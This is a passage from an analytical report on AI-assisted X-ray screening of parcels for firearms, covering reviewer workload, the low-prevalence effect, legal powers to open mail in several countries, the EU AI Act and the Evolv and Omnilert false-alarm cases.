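| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Over 100 professional inspectors | Real airport bags | Mostly power banks |
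| Zhou, 2026 | 18 students | Simulated subway bags | Guns and blades |

In the three most recent studies, about a quarter or more of the images contained a target. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced alarms to do more harm in real work, where targets are much rarer.

### Does a human in the loop make the search reliable?

A reviewer can make the search more reliable only by finding guns that the software missed. To do that, the reviewer must see the unflagged images, search them carefully even though they almost never contain a gun, and not share the software's weaknesses. Reviewers who are shown only alarms never see the unflagged images, and those who do see them are more likely to miss a gun because guns are so rare (the low-prevalence effect). A service may truthfully say that "a person makes every decision to open a parcel" and still miss more guns than the software would alone, because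 a person who sees only alarms can cancel them but cannot add new ones.

CATSA argues that alarm-only viewing focuses officers' attention on higher-risk images and makes detection more consistent. Suppliers also support it. Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security* describes the concept as well proven after several years of use before it reached passenger checkpoints. In Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence*, an executive of a detection software company estimates that fewer than 5% of bags would need a person's judgement. An interview by Bahic in *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening* presents the operator's new role as handling exceptions. However, years of use are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody checks the bags that the software clears for missed guns.

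The argument about attention is stronger, and the running example of a million parcels with ten targets supports it. At the Durham study's error rates, about one flagged parcel in 2,500 contains a target. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each image would therefore see a target about once per eight-hour shift when viewing only flagged images, compared with once every 35 shifts when viewing all of them. That is often enough for the reviewer to remember the previous target, though still very rare by the standards of any experiment.

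Searching the unflagged images would also find few targets. The software misses about 2.2 of the ten targets, and viewing the 980,000 unflagged images takes about 2,700 hours. If reviewers spotted 35% of the missed targets, they would find 0.8 of a target, or one for every 3,500 hours or so of viewing. At five minutes per parcel, officers could open more than 32,000 additional parcels in 2,700 hours. A service could therefore lower the software's threshold and open more parcels instead.

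This reply holds only if lowering the threshold recovers the missed guns, and a lower threshold cannot recover guns that the software never drew a box around. The reply also depends on a detection rate that few services have measured on their own parcels. Alarm-only viewing therefore seems defensible for kinds of weapon that the software has found reliably in a seeded test, but premature for components that nobody has tested. As a compromise, reviewers could view every image from parcels that the service's risk model selects and only the flagged images from the rest.

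### Time, shifts and breaks

Reviewers need enough time to check an alarm and then search the rest of the image. Huegli and colleagues gave screeners 15 seconds per bag, a limit that many airports use, and the inspectors in the Chinese airport data averaged about 21 seconds. At Incheon, a journalist saw parcel images pass in a few seconds each. Reviewers can spend longer on each image if they view only those that the software flags. If two reviewers each spent a full minute on every one of the 19,800 flagged images in the running example, the work would take 660 hours in total, about a quarter of the time needed to view all million images for ten seconds each.

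More time alone may not overcome the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried forcing people to answer more slowly, without success, though Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which a delay helped. A sensible minimum is to let reviewers choose when the next image appears instead of tying it to the belt's movement.

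EU rules require airport screeners to take a break of at least 10 minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. Parcel services could start with the same limit and adjust it after comparing test results from the beginning and end of each session. CASRA (2025) describes attention as lowest in the first hours after waking, with a dip around midday and a rapid fall before sleep. Sorting centres could therefore shorten night sessions or send difficult images to a site where it is daytime.

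### Practice and feedback

Threat image projection can make targets less rare for reviewers by inserting stored images of weapons into harmless scans. The system records the reviewer's response, then tells them it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) notes that this also gives screeners regular feedback, which they can't get from real threats because those are too rare. At airports, it raises the share of images with a target to about 2% to 4%.

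Inserting test images could also reduce alarm fatigue. Suppose a parcel service inserts a gun or component into 2% of images, and the software flags these at the Durham rate. About 44% of alarms would then mark a real or inserted target. In the 2020 experiment, screeners accepted 48% of alarms when a similar share were correct. Viewing the extra images would take about 43 hours per million parcels. Some of the inserted items should have no alarm or a misplaced one, so that reviewers keep searching outside the frames. If reviewers normally see only images with alarms, the system would have to deliberately show them the test images without one.

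*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that projection, or inserting known targets into the images, did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image in a simulated breast-screening task. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only one raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. It placed short bursts of images with many targets and immediate feedback between long periods with few targets and no feedback. A parcel service could begin each session with such a burst and then check whether the benefit justifies opening more parcels.

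Feedback can make reviewers worse if it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. Summaries after a block of images had no reliable effect, but that result comes from a single publication.

Reviewers should learn what officers found in opened parcels, because it teaches them which harmless objects resemble gun parts. But if they receive thousands of reports of harmless contents for every gun, they will probably learn to dismiss alarms. It would be better to group the harmless results by type of object in a weekly summary and to report every real gun, missed seeded target and wrongly dismissed alarm individually.

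Training before the job can cover more kinds of weapon than a reviewer would see at work. Herald Business reports that South Korea's customs training institute has built a simulator with 6,640 sets of X-ray images, where trainees practise deciding whether a scan shows hidden contraband. The institute also trains staff from Korea Post and supports a plan to certify reviewers. A certificate would be more useful if the test included loose components, long runs of harmless parcels and alarms from the software reviewers use, because these are harder to deal with than recognising a gun in a classroom.

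### A second reader and the freedom to overrule

If two reviewers each find 80% of guns and their errors are independent, together they find 96%. In practice they share the same training and the same expectation that nothing is there, so their errors are probably not independent. Having two people search together did not help in the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. A second reviewer should therefore work separately, without seeing the first decision, and either reviewer should be able to send the parcel for opening. Reviewing every image twice would double the work, so a service could reserve the second review for alarms that the first reviewer wants to dismiss.

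It is harder to decide how freely reviewers may dismiss alarms. Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions when fewer than half of alarms are correct, and CASRA specifies that screeners should then send every flagged bag for a further search. Huegli and colleagues agree, but want screeners to keep viewing the images because the software still misses some bombs. Airports can search every flagged bag if the false alarm rate is about 5% or less. With parcels, even a 2% rate would mean opening more than many services could handle.

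The rule could instead let reviewers send any unflagged parcel for opening but restrict when they can dismiss an alarm. Before dismissing one, they would have to name the object inside the frame, check it in every available view and search the rest of the image. *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger, 2018) suggests that a fixed procedure for resolving alarms on screen could improve detection with three-dimensional images. If the reviewer could not identify the object, or if the software's score was very high, the parcel would go to a second reviewer or straight to opening. By recording each dismissal, the service could also use seeded parcels to check how often reviewers dismiss correct alarms.

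## What happens to a parcel after an alarm

When a reviewer confirms an alarm, the parcel leaves the belt and goes to an officer. The officer has to find out what object the software flagged, whether it is part of a gun and whether the addressee is allowed to have it.

### From the belt to the inspection table

Services differ in the details, but a sound procedure looks roughly like this:

| Step | What staff do | What they record |
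|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Move the parcel to a secure area | Tracking number, time, image, software version, reviewer's decision |
| Second scan | X-ray the parcel from another side, or use CT | New image, and whether the suspicious shape is still there |
| Paper check | Compare the image with the declaration and look for a permit | Declared contents, permit number, earlier shipments |
| Opening | Open the box under safety rules and find the item | Legal ground, officers' names, photographs |
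| Identification | Ask a firearms specialist to examine the item | Type, markings, serial number, working condition |
| Outcome | Release the parcel, seize it or pass it to investigators | Decision, reason, time, who took custody |

The second scan is the quickest way to clear a parcel, because a new angle may separate overlapping objects. If the suspicious shape remains, the officer checks whether the declared contents could explain it. First impressions can be wrong at this stage. An officer at Incheon told Financial News that they had nearly overlooked a spice container, but they consulted colleagues and another inspection found ketamine inside.

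Opening a parcel that may contain a gun calls for stricter rules than opening one with ordinary undeclared goods. The officer works at a clear bench, treats any gun as loaded, and keeps it pointed in a safe direction until a trained person has checked the chamber. Wires or unexplained powder are reasons to stop, clear the area and call bomb technicians. Lawfully posted guns can be dangerous too. The American postal workers' union filed a court brief on the physical dangers that mailed handguns would pose to postal staff (APWU, 2026).

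Drugs are easier to identify on the spot than gun parts. Officers at Incheon have a portable Raman spectrometer, which shines light on a substance and can identify about 20 drugs. No such test can show that a steel tube is a gun part, because its composition does not indicate what it is for. A specialist has to measure it, look for markings and check whether it fits a known gun. A small site may have to send photographs or the part itself to a laboratory, which can take days.

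If the item is harmless or lawful, staff reseal the box and return it to the belt. Otherwise, they seize the item, or investigators arrange a controlled delivery.

A parcel that contains no firearm or component often waits longer for an officer than the inspection itself takes. Suppose a site scans 150,000 parcels a day, the software flags 1.98% of them, and reviewers send one flagged parcel in ten, or about 300 a day, to officers for a five-minute check. If officers can open only 250 a day, the queue grows by about 50 a day. After a month, about 1,500 parcels are waiting, and a parcel joining the queue waits about six days.

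### Who may open mail, and on what grounds

In the United States, whether officers may open a parcel after an alarm depends mainly on whether it has crossed the border. Customs officers may examine all mail arriving from abroad, apart from certain official and diplomatic mail, under regulations reproduced by FindLaw. According to GPO's *Title 19 CFR 145*, they may open sealed letter-class mail only if it appears to hold something besides correspondence and they have "reasonable cause to suspect" merchandise or contraband. If it appears to hold only correspondence, they need a warrant or written permission from the sender or addressee, according to the customs policy on CustomsMobile. Most parcels are not letter-class mail, so customs can open them without any alarm.

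The Supreme Court upheld these border searches in United States v. Ramsey (1977). According to Justia's summary, an inspector in New York opened envelopes because they came from Thailand, a known source of narcotics, and were bulky and much heavier than normal airmail letters. The envelopes contained heroin. Under the policy, each officer judges whether there is "reasonable cause" from all the circumstances, and no percentage is set.

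An alarm alone would be weak evidence for such a judgement. In the running example of a million parcels with ten targets, about one alarm in 2,500 is correct. If reviewers then accept 80% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones, about one in 160 of the parcels with accepted alarms contains a target. A shape that the officer recognises, or a declaration that does not match the image, would add much more evidence.

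A separate statute, *19 USC 1583* (OpenJurist), lets customs search outbound and transit mail at the border without a warrant, subject to conditions. Officers need reasonable cause to search sealed mail, and they also need a warrant if the item weighs 16 ounces (about 450 grams) or less.

Sealed mail sent within the United States has much stronger protection. In Ex parte Jackson (1878), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches covers sealed mail. Postal inspectors therefore normally need a warrant. A judge will issue one only if there is a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime, and a chance of 1 in 160 would be far too low.

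The rules for X-raying sealed domestic mail differ from those for opening it. Section 233.11 of the postal regulations lets the chief postal inspector order screening without a warrant when there is a credible threat that certain mail contains explosives or nonmailable firearms. Staff must limit the search to that mail and may not open sealed items unless they reasonably suspect an immediate danger.

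Article 10 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes the privacy of correspondence and post inviolable and allows restrictions only under a statute. Under the Criminal Code, postal employees face up to five years in prison if, without authority, they open a sealed item or use technical means to learn its contents without opening it. Technical means seem to include X-rays, so a German carrier wanting to run a gun detector on domestic parcels would first need a legal basis, such as aviation security law.

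Under German customs law, postal operators must hand an item to customs if there are sufficient factual signs that it breaches an import, export or transit ban, and the Customs Administration Act restricts postal secrecy for this purpose. Goods from outside the EU go to customs in any case. Parcels from other EU countries normally do not, so gun parts bought elsewhere in the EU can arrive without passing through customs. In a criminal investigation, seizing a suspect's mail requires a court order. A prosecutor can order the seizure in urgent cases, but the order lapses unless a court confirms it within three working days.

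In the United Kingdom, ordinary legislation governs when a parcel may be opened. Under the Postal Services Act 2000, anyone who intentionally opens or delays mail in transit without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. But the act applies customs law to post that crosses the border, so officers can examine a parcel from abroad much as they would other imported goods. A postal operator that suspects a parcel contains a prohibited import may detain it and pass it to customs. Opening a domestic parcel in transit generally counts as interception under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and investigators usually need a warrant to do it.

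| Country | Parcel from abroad | Sealed parcel sent within the country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Customs may open it, with extra limits for sealed letters | Warrant, except in immediate danger |
| Germany | Customs may examine goods from outside the EU | Court order, or a prosecutor's order in urgent cases |
| United Kingdom | Customs may examine it like other imports | Usually a warrant |

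### What a courier may do

A private courier's power to open a parcel comes mainly from its contract with the sender, which usually reserves a right to inspect shipments. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The US Supreme Court held that the constitutional limits on searches did not apply to the employees, because they were private parties acting on their own. Those limits might well have applied if the agents had asked them to open the package. A courier that runs detection software at the request of the police could therefore lose some of its freedom to search. In Germany, postal secrecy binds private parcel companies too, so a contract clause may not be enough to let them open a parcel.

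A courier's contract can ban items that the law allows. FedEx and UPS accept firearms only from federally licensed shippers with whom they have an arrangement, and DHL does not accept them at all, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of 18 U.S.C. § 1715* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion. A courier that finds a lawful pistol may report it to the authorities or refuse to carry it but, unlike customs, cannot declare it forfeit.

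### Correct detections of lawful items

A detector may correctly find a gun that a licensed dealer has imported with a permit. The officer can check the gun's serial number against the permit and release the parcel if they match. A permit shortens the inspection but should not replace it, because the contents may differ from what the permit covers.

Deactivated guns, which collectors and film companies buy, also cause alarms because they keep the outline and much of the metal of a working weapon. EU rules specify how to disable each essential component and require a marking and a certificate. An officer can check the certificate in minutes, but may need a specialist to confirm that the deactivation meets the standard.

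Parts are more complicated because countries control different ones. British firearms law treats a barrel, a frame and a bolt as component parts of a firearm, but not a grip or a magazine. In the United States, the part that counts as a firearm is the frame or receiver, which holds the firing mechanism. Federal law does not require a background check to buy a barrel on its own, but importing one generally requires a permit from ATF, the federal firearms bureau. A barrel that would be legal in a domestic parcel can therefore be contraband if it arrives from abroad without a permit.

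### Posting handguns in the United States

US law on mailed handguns was unsettled in late 2026. In 1927, Congress barred the mailing of pistols, revolvers and other concealable firearms. Under the U.S. Postal Service's *432 Mailability*, handguns can be mailed only between listed parties, chiefly licensed businesses and certain officials. Private owners can mail unloaded rifles and shotguns.

On 15 January 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the 1927 ban is unconstitutional for handguns and other protected firearms. It reasoned that the right to keep and bear arms includes receiving them and taking them to places of lawful use. Since the large couriers refuse private shippers, someone travelling by bus from Washington to Philadelphia may have no way to bring a handgun. Under a 2022 Supreme Court decision, the government must then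 show that the restriction fits a historical tradition, and the office found no close precedent. One of the nearest was a 1645 ban on taking munitions out of New Netherland, which followed illegal sales to Native Americans. The office said that the Justice Department should stop prosecuting cases involving protected firearms and that the Postal Service should change its rules.

The U.S. Postal Service's *Revised Mailing Standards for Firearms* (2026), proposed on 2 April, would let people post lawful handguns on the same terms as rifles and shotguns. The gun would have to be unloaded, and private senders would need tracking and a signature on delivery. The agency deferred to the Justice Department on the constitutional question and declined to consider comments on it.

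Under the proposed rule, an owner could mail a handgun to someone else in the same state. The rule for mailing one to another state is less clear. Hill (2026), in *Trump administration thinks maybe it's okay to let people send handguns*, reports that people could only mail a gun to themselves, in the care of another person, but the proposed text refers to owners mailing guns "to themselves or another person". Senders would still have to obey other federal laws on transfers between states. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration's Proposed Changes to Remote Firearm Purchases and Transfers* (2026) notes that unlicensed sellers do not have to run background checks, so a buyer could receive a handgun by mail without one.

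Supporters see the change as equal treatment for a common and lawful weapon. Opponents argue that it would help people barred from owning guns to get them, and that the executive cannot set aside a law passed by Congress. The California Attorney General's office (2026) announced in May that 22 attorneys general had objected. According to the Delaware Department of Justice (2026), no court had found the statute invalid in almost a century. Delaware, New York and New Jersey had joined Shreve v. USPS to defend the statute after the federal government declined to. The Justice Department argued in a filing, quoted in News2A's *DOJ Numb to Infringements on Second Amendment Liberties*, that waiting "several more months" for a final postal rule would not irreparably harm the plaintiffs.

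The Congressional Research Service still described the rule as a proposal on 6 August, and *Guns, the Mail, and Don Jr* (Figliuzzi, 2026) did the same on 7 October. If the rule is still a proposal, the statute and the old postal rules are unchanged, but the Justice Department, which is responsible for prosecutions, considers most of the ban unenforceable. Postal staff who find a privately mailed handgun must report it to the Postal Inspection Service, but the sender is unlikely to face federal charges for mailing it.

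Under the proposal, a clear image of a pistol in a private domestic parcel would no longer suggest a breach of postal rules. Reviewers could not look for a label, because senders are not allowed to mark the outside of a parcel to show that it contains a gun. The power to screen sealed mail for nonmailable firearms would also cover fewer guns.

Under the proposal, machine guns would remain nonmailable, as would parts designed solely to convert another weapon into one. The ban would also still cover guns that metal detectors and X-ray machines cannot detect once the grips, stock and magazine are removed. In domestic mail, finding a small conversion device would then be more useful than finding a complete pistol. Customs checks would change little, because imported guns would still need a permit.

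### Notice, delay and appeal

If officers open a parcel and find nothing wrong, the addressee may learn of the search only from the tape on the box or a pause in the tracking record. A longer detention usually gives a right to an explanation. US customs has five working days after a carrier presents goods for examination to release or detain them. If it detains them, it must notify the importer within five working days of that decision, giving the reason and the expected length of the detention. If customs has not decided within 30 days of presentation, the importer can treat the delay as a refusal and protest against it.

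These limits do not apply when another agency decides whether the goods may enter. That may exclude many gun cases, because ATF issues the import permits. Domestic mail has no fixed limit in days. In United States v. Van Leeuwen (1970), the Supreme Court accepted a delay of 29 hours while officers obtained a warrant, but it did not set a general limit.

Authorities send a formal notice after a seizure, although investigators may delay it if they plan a controlled delivery. The notice gives the legal ground for the seizure but need not mention that software flagged the parcel. In the United States, the owner normally has 30 days to petition customs for the item's return, or can file a claim that sends the case to court. In Britain, the owner has one month to contest the seizure. If the owner does so, customs must ask a court to confirm the seizure. If nobody objects in time, the item is forfeited.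 In Germany, the deadline for objecting to a customs decision is also usually one month. If investigators have seized a person's mail, that person can ask a court to review the order.

These procedures help an addressee more than a sender abroad, who may know only that the parcel never arrived. They also take time and sometimes involve legal fees, so few people will use them over a €20 bracket that an officer mistook for a gun part.

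Compensation for damage depends on who caused it. The U.S. Postal Service proposal would allow a claim if the service loses a gun or damages it so badly that repair would cost more than the gun is worth. For international air cargo, the Montreal Convention frees the carrier from liability for damage caused by a public authority during entry or exit checks. The owner then has to claim from customs, and the officer's photographs may be the best evidence of what the contents looked like when the box was opened.

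### Korea's second inspection

Since 1 April 2026, South Korea has sent all international mail through five inland mail centres after the first customs inspection at the airport or seaport. Staff at the centres can X-ray and open the mail again to look for drugs. DigitalToday reports that a pilot at one centre, Dong Seoul, inspected about 2,400 items a day from late December 2025. Over the past five years, international mail accounted for 461 drug cases, about 51% of the total.

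The second inspection led to three drug seizures totalling 1,159.3 grams in 60 days, according to Korea Times' *Customs agency's secondary mail screening nets 3 drug smuggling cases*. Customs considers this proof that the system works. The summary does not mention guns, or how many innocent parcels officers opened to make the three seizures. If the five centres together inspected only as many items as the pilot did, they checked 144,000, or 48,000 for each seizure, but the real number is probably much higher.

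The three cases are still informative because the first inspection had missed all of them. Screening services rarely have such a count of known misses. If the second inspection catches half of the drug parcels that reach it, the first let through about six in those 60 days.

The same method could help measure how often firearms and components are missed, but guns are so rare that collecting enough cases would take a long time. The count would also be too low if both inspections tended to miss the same items, so the second inspection would be more useful if it used a different view or a CT scanner.

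## Who answers for misses and wrong alarms

A gun can get through because the supplier trained the detector on too few components, the agency set the threshold too high, or a reviewer dismissed a correct alarm, or through some combination of these. An investigator therefore needs to know who controlled each step and to have records from each party.

### Who controls what

| | Controls | Records to keep |
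|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Training data, the model, updates, claims about performance | Test results for each version, the number of different weapons tested, known weaknesses |
| Customs agency, postal operator or courier | Which parcels to scan, the threshold, the viewing arrangement, staffing, time per image | Who approved each setting and when, alarm counts, workload, seeded-test results |
| Reviewer | The decision on each image shown | The decision, its time, the reason for dismissing an alarm |
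| Overseer | Minimum standards, audits, the power to suspend | Audit findings, orders, the operator's replies |

The overseer could be a national audit office, an inspectorate or an aviation authority, as long as it neither sells nor runs the software.

It is least clear who is responsible for the threshold. A supplier may deliver the software with a recommended setting, which the agency accepts without much thought, so neither regards the choice as its own. The contract should name an official who approves the threshold and every later change to it. If a courier screens parcels at the request of customs, customs should answer for the list of targets and the error rates it accepts, and the courier should answer for running the system as agreed.

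### Why blaming the last reviewer fails

Suppose the software flags 90 of 100 guns and reviewers, who see only flagged images, accept 80% of those alarms. Of the 28 guns that get through, reviewers never see 10. They dismiss the other 18, but under conditions that others set. At ten seconds per image, a reviewer sees 2,880 images in an eight-hour shift, perhaps one of them with a gun. Airport screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives when their detection aid raised many false ones, and the agency chooses the aid and its threshold.

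Punishing reviewers for misses also makes more work for the officers who open parcels. If a worried reviewer sends 10% of those 2,880 images for opening instead of 5%, the officers get 24 hours of work from that shift instead of 12. Their supervisor will soon ask for fewer openings, and the reviewer will then be under pressure both to flag fewer parcels and to avoid misses.

Reviewers are still responsible for what they control, such as looking at each image and following the rules for dismissing an alarm. A fair check is to show several reviewers the same inserted targets under the same workload. If most of them miss the same part, the cause is probably the image, the software or the training. If one reviewer misses far more than the rest, the cause may lie with that reviewer, although chance also produces large differences. Among equally skilled reviewers who each dismiss 20 of 100 targets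 on average, individual totals would usually fall between about 12 and 28.

### Does the EU AI Act cover parcel screening?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These duties include risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and a stated level of accuracy. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products.

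Software that only searches parcels for guns seems to fall outside Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, whether customs, the police or a courier runs it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive, and none of its law-enforcement or border entries covers finding objects in parcels. The law-enforcement entries cover polygraphs, profiling, and systems that assess the reliability of evidence or someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim. The border entries cover polygraphs, visa and asylum applications, the identification of people, and the risk posed by people who want to enter or stay. The Act's preamble also excludes systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities from the law-enforcement category.

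Outsourcing does not change this result. According to the draft guidelines, "on behalf of" covers private firms that carry out an authority's work, so a courier's software would have the same status as the authority's own. Adding a human reviewer does not change the result either, because the system's class depends on the purpose its provider intends for it.

The result could change if the scanning system were linked to software that assesses people. Under the draft guidelines, several connected AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A system that combined the scan with an addressee's purchases to estimate whether that person traffics guns would probably be high-risk, although a model based only on routes and types of goods probably would not be.

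Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers. A program that rates reviewers by the alarms they dismiss could therefore be high-risk even though the gun detector that raises those alarms is not.

The product route looks unlikely too. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, software counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, even if it is built into a regulated product. A supplier might well describe gun detection in those terms, but the scanner would also have to fall under one of the listed product laws and require an outside assessment. Aviation security law is on the list, but in a part where the AI Act takes effect mainly through later aviation rules, so any such duties for screening air cargo before loading would come from those rules.

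The high-risk duties do not apply yet in any case. Annex III systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026 are also still a draft, and the final version may treat borderline cases differently.

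One duty does apply to ordinary parcel detectors. Suppliers and operators of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. This is weaker than the duty in the original Act, which required them to *ensure* a sufficient level of understanding. But a courier that gave its reviewers no training on the software would still have trouble meeting the amended duty.

### American and British rules

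In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21 on US federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet minimum standards for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not meet the standards unless a senior official grants a waiver.

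The memorandum's list of uses presumed to be high-impact does not include parcel X-rays, so each agency has to decide whether its use is high-impact. If an officer opens every parcel that triggers an alarm, the alarm is clearly the principal basis for the search. If a reviewer looks first, the agency can argue that the reviewer's judgement is the principal basis. Customs could add that it is allowed to open most foreign parcels without any alarm.

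That argument leaves out the parcels that raise no alarm. Under alarm-only viewing, the software alone clears them, and a missed gun affects public safety. An agency that uses this arrangement therefore has good reason to treat the software as high-impact.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes U.S. Customs and Border Protection, publishes an inventory of its AI uses and marks those it considers high-impact. An entry can show that an agency uses a system and whether certain safeguards are in place, but it does not have to include detection or false alarm rates. The department can also leave out sensitive uses. The Postal Inspection Service is part of the Postal Service, so its software would not appear in the inventory.

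Britain requires central government departments, including the Home Office, which runs Border Force, and the tax and customs department, to publish algorithmic transparency records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. A record describes the tool's purpose, data and human oversight, and has a field for the model's performance, but the standard for these records sets no limit on errors. Departments can withhold details to protect national security or law enforcement.

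| Rule | Customs | Police | Private courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Probably not, for object detection alone | Probably not, for object detection alone | Probably not, for object detection alone |
| US high-impact rules | Yes, if the agency classes the use as high-impact | Federal agencies only | No |
| Homeland Security inventory | Yes, except sensitive uses | Only agencies within the department | No |
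| British transparency records | Yes, with exemptions | Not required of police forces | No |

A private courier that chooses to run a gun detector on its own parcels therefore has almost no AI-specific duties in any of these places, though general law still applies. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and property damage but not delay alone, and someone injured with a smuggled gun would have to show that a software defect contributed to the injury.

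### Evolv: a supplier's claims

No published case seems to have tested who is responsible when parcel-screening software makes an error. Two American cases about other weapon detectors give some idea of what could happen.

Evolv sells walk-through scanners for people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of falsely advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity afterwards, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv added a more sensitive setting in 2023, but warned that this setting would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff.

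Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars misleading claims about detection, false alarms, test results, labour costs and several other matters. Before making any claim on these subjects, the company must have evidence from tests that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, but not those that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, probably because they had had a chance to see how the scanner performed.

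Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* reports high customer satisfaction and successful detections, but quotes Professor Rachel Greenstadt on "a big gap between the promises and the reality". Customers seldom notice misses, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how often misses occur.

The order holds the supplier responsible for its claims, not for the missed knife. It imposes no fine and awards nothing to the injured student. A supplier that promised little could miss just as many weapons without violating the order. Still, a customs service could copy the FTC's evidence standard into a contract and require the supplier to hand over the tests behind every figure in its offer.

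### Maryland: a cancelled alert

The second case involves Omnilert, software that searches security camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County with a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
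| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a safety facilitator with the police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police drew their guns on Allen and handcuffed him. School officials said at the time that Omnilert was working as intended. The reviewers had also done their job, recognising the false alarm within two minutes, but the principal did not know that they had cancelled it.

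Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the alert, which went to 15 people, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the later text about the cancellation. The district said it had trained its administrators but could not produce attendance logs. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police.

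Even the cause of the alert is disputed. The company said the lighting on the bag caused it, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand. The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, but Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part.

The district retrained its staff and adopted the recommendations. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that a few weeks after the first incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to a second school in the county, where they found no weapon. Better handling of cancellations helps only when a reviewer has recognised the false alarm.

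Four students sued the company Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026, according to *Omnilert*, an account by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The students claim that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent. They also allege that the company's human reviewers saw the image first and forwarded it, a step that the district's timeline does not mention. They want damages and a ban on the software until the county has proper procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

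*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, because a protocol existed and three people followed it. The weakness was in what happened after they cancelled the alert. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test of supplier liability. If the court finds Omnilert negligent, suppliers of other detectors may have to consider how customers pass on corrections as well as how often the software makes mistakes.

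### Passing on a correction

A reviewer may likewise cancel a parcel alarm too late, after the conveyor has moved the parcel to the inspection area or a courier has sent the image to the police.

Text messages made the failure in Maryland more likely, because the alert and the cancellation arrived separately. A parcel service should keep one live record for each parcel, linked to its tracking number, and send colleagues a link to that record instead of a copy of the image. Anyone about to open the parcel, detain it or call the police would then see whether the alarm has been cancelled.

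Fewer people should receive the alarm. If each of 15 recipients has a 2% chance of overlooking a cancellation, and they act independently, the chance that at least one overlooks it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. With three recipients, it is about 6%. The district sent principals alerts only to keep them informed, but a principal who sees what looks like a gun will want to act.

The record should also show where the suspicion came from. By the time officers reached Kenwood High School, they were responding to a "suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds like a witness report. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's concern that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved. When a courier reports a parcel to customs, or customs reports it to the police, the message should therefore identify the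 software as the source and give the reviewer's decision. If reviewers later cancel the alarm, they must notify every agency that received it. Risk databases must also be corrected, or the addressee's parcels may keep being searched because of a false alarm.

Reviewers sometimes dismiss correct alarms, so people also need a way to challenge a cancellation. The Lawyers' Committee wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation, which is sensible when overriding it may bring armed police. For parcels, the rule can depend on the consequence. Any reviewer could ask to have a parcel opened after its alarm was cancelled, because a mistake wastes a few minutes, but police should not visit an addressee because of an image alone.

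### A workable scheme

No single rule requires a parcel service to do all of the following, but a service could write it into its contracts and procedures.

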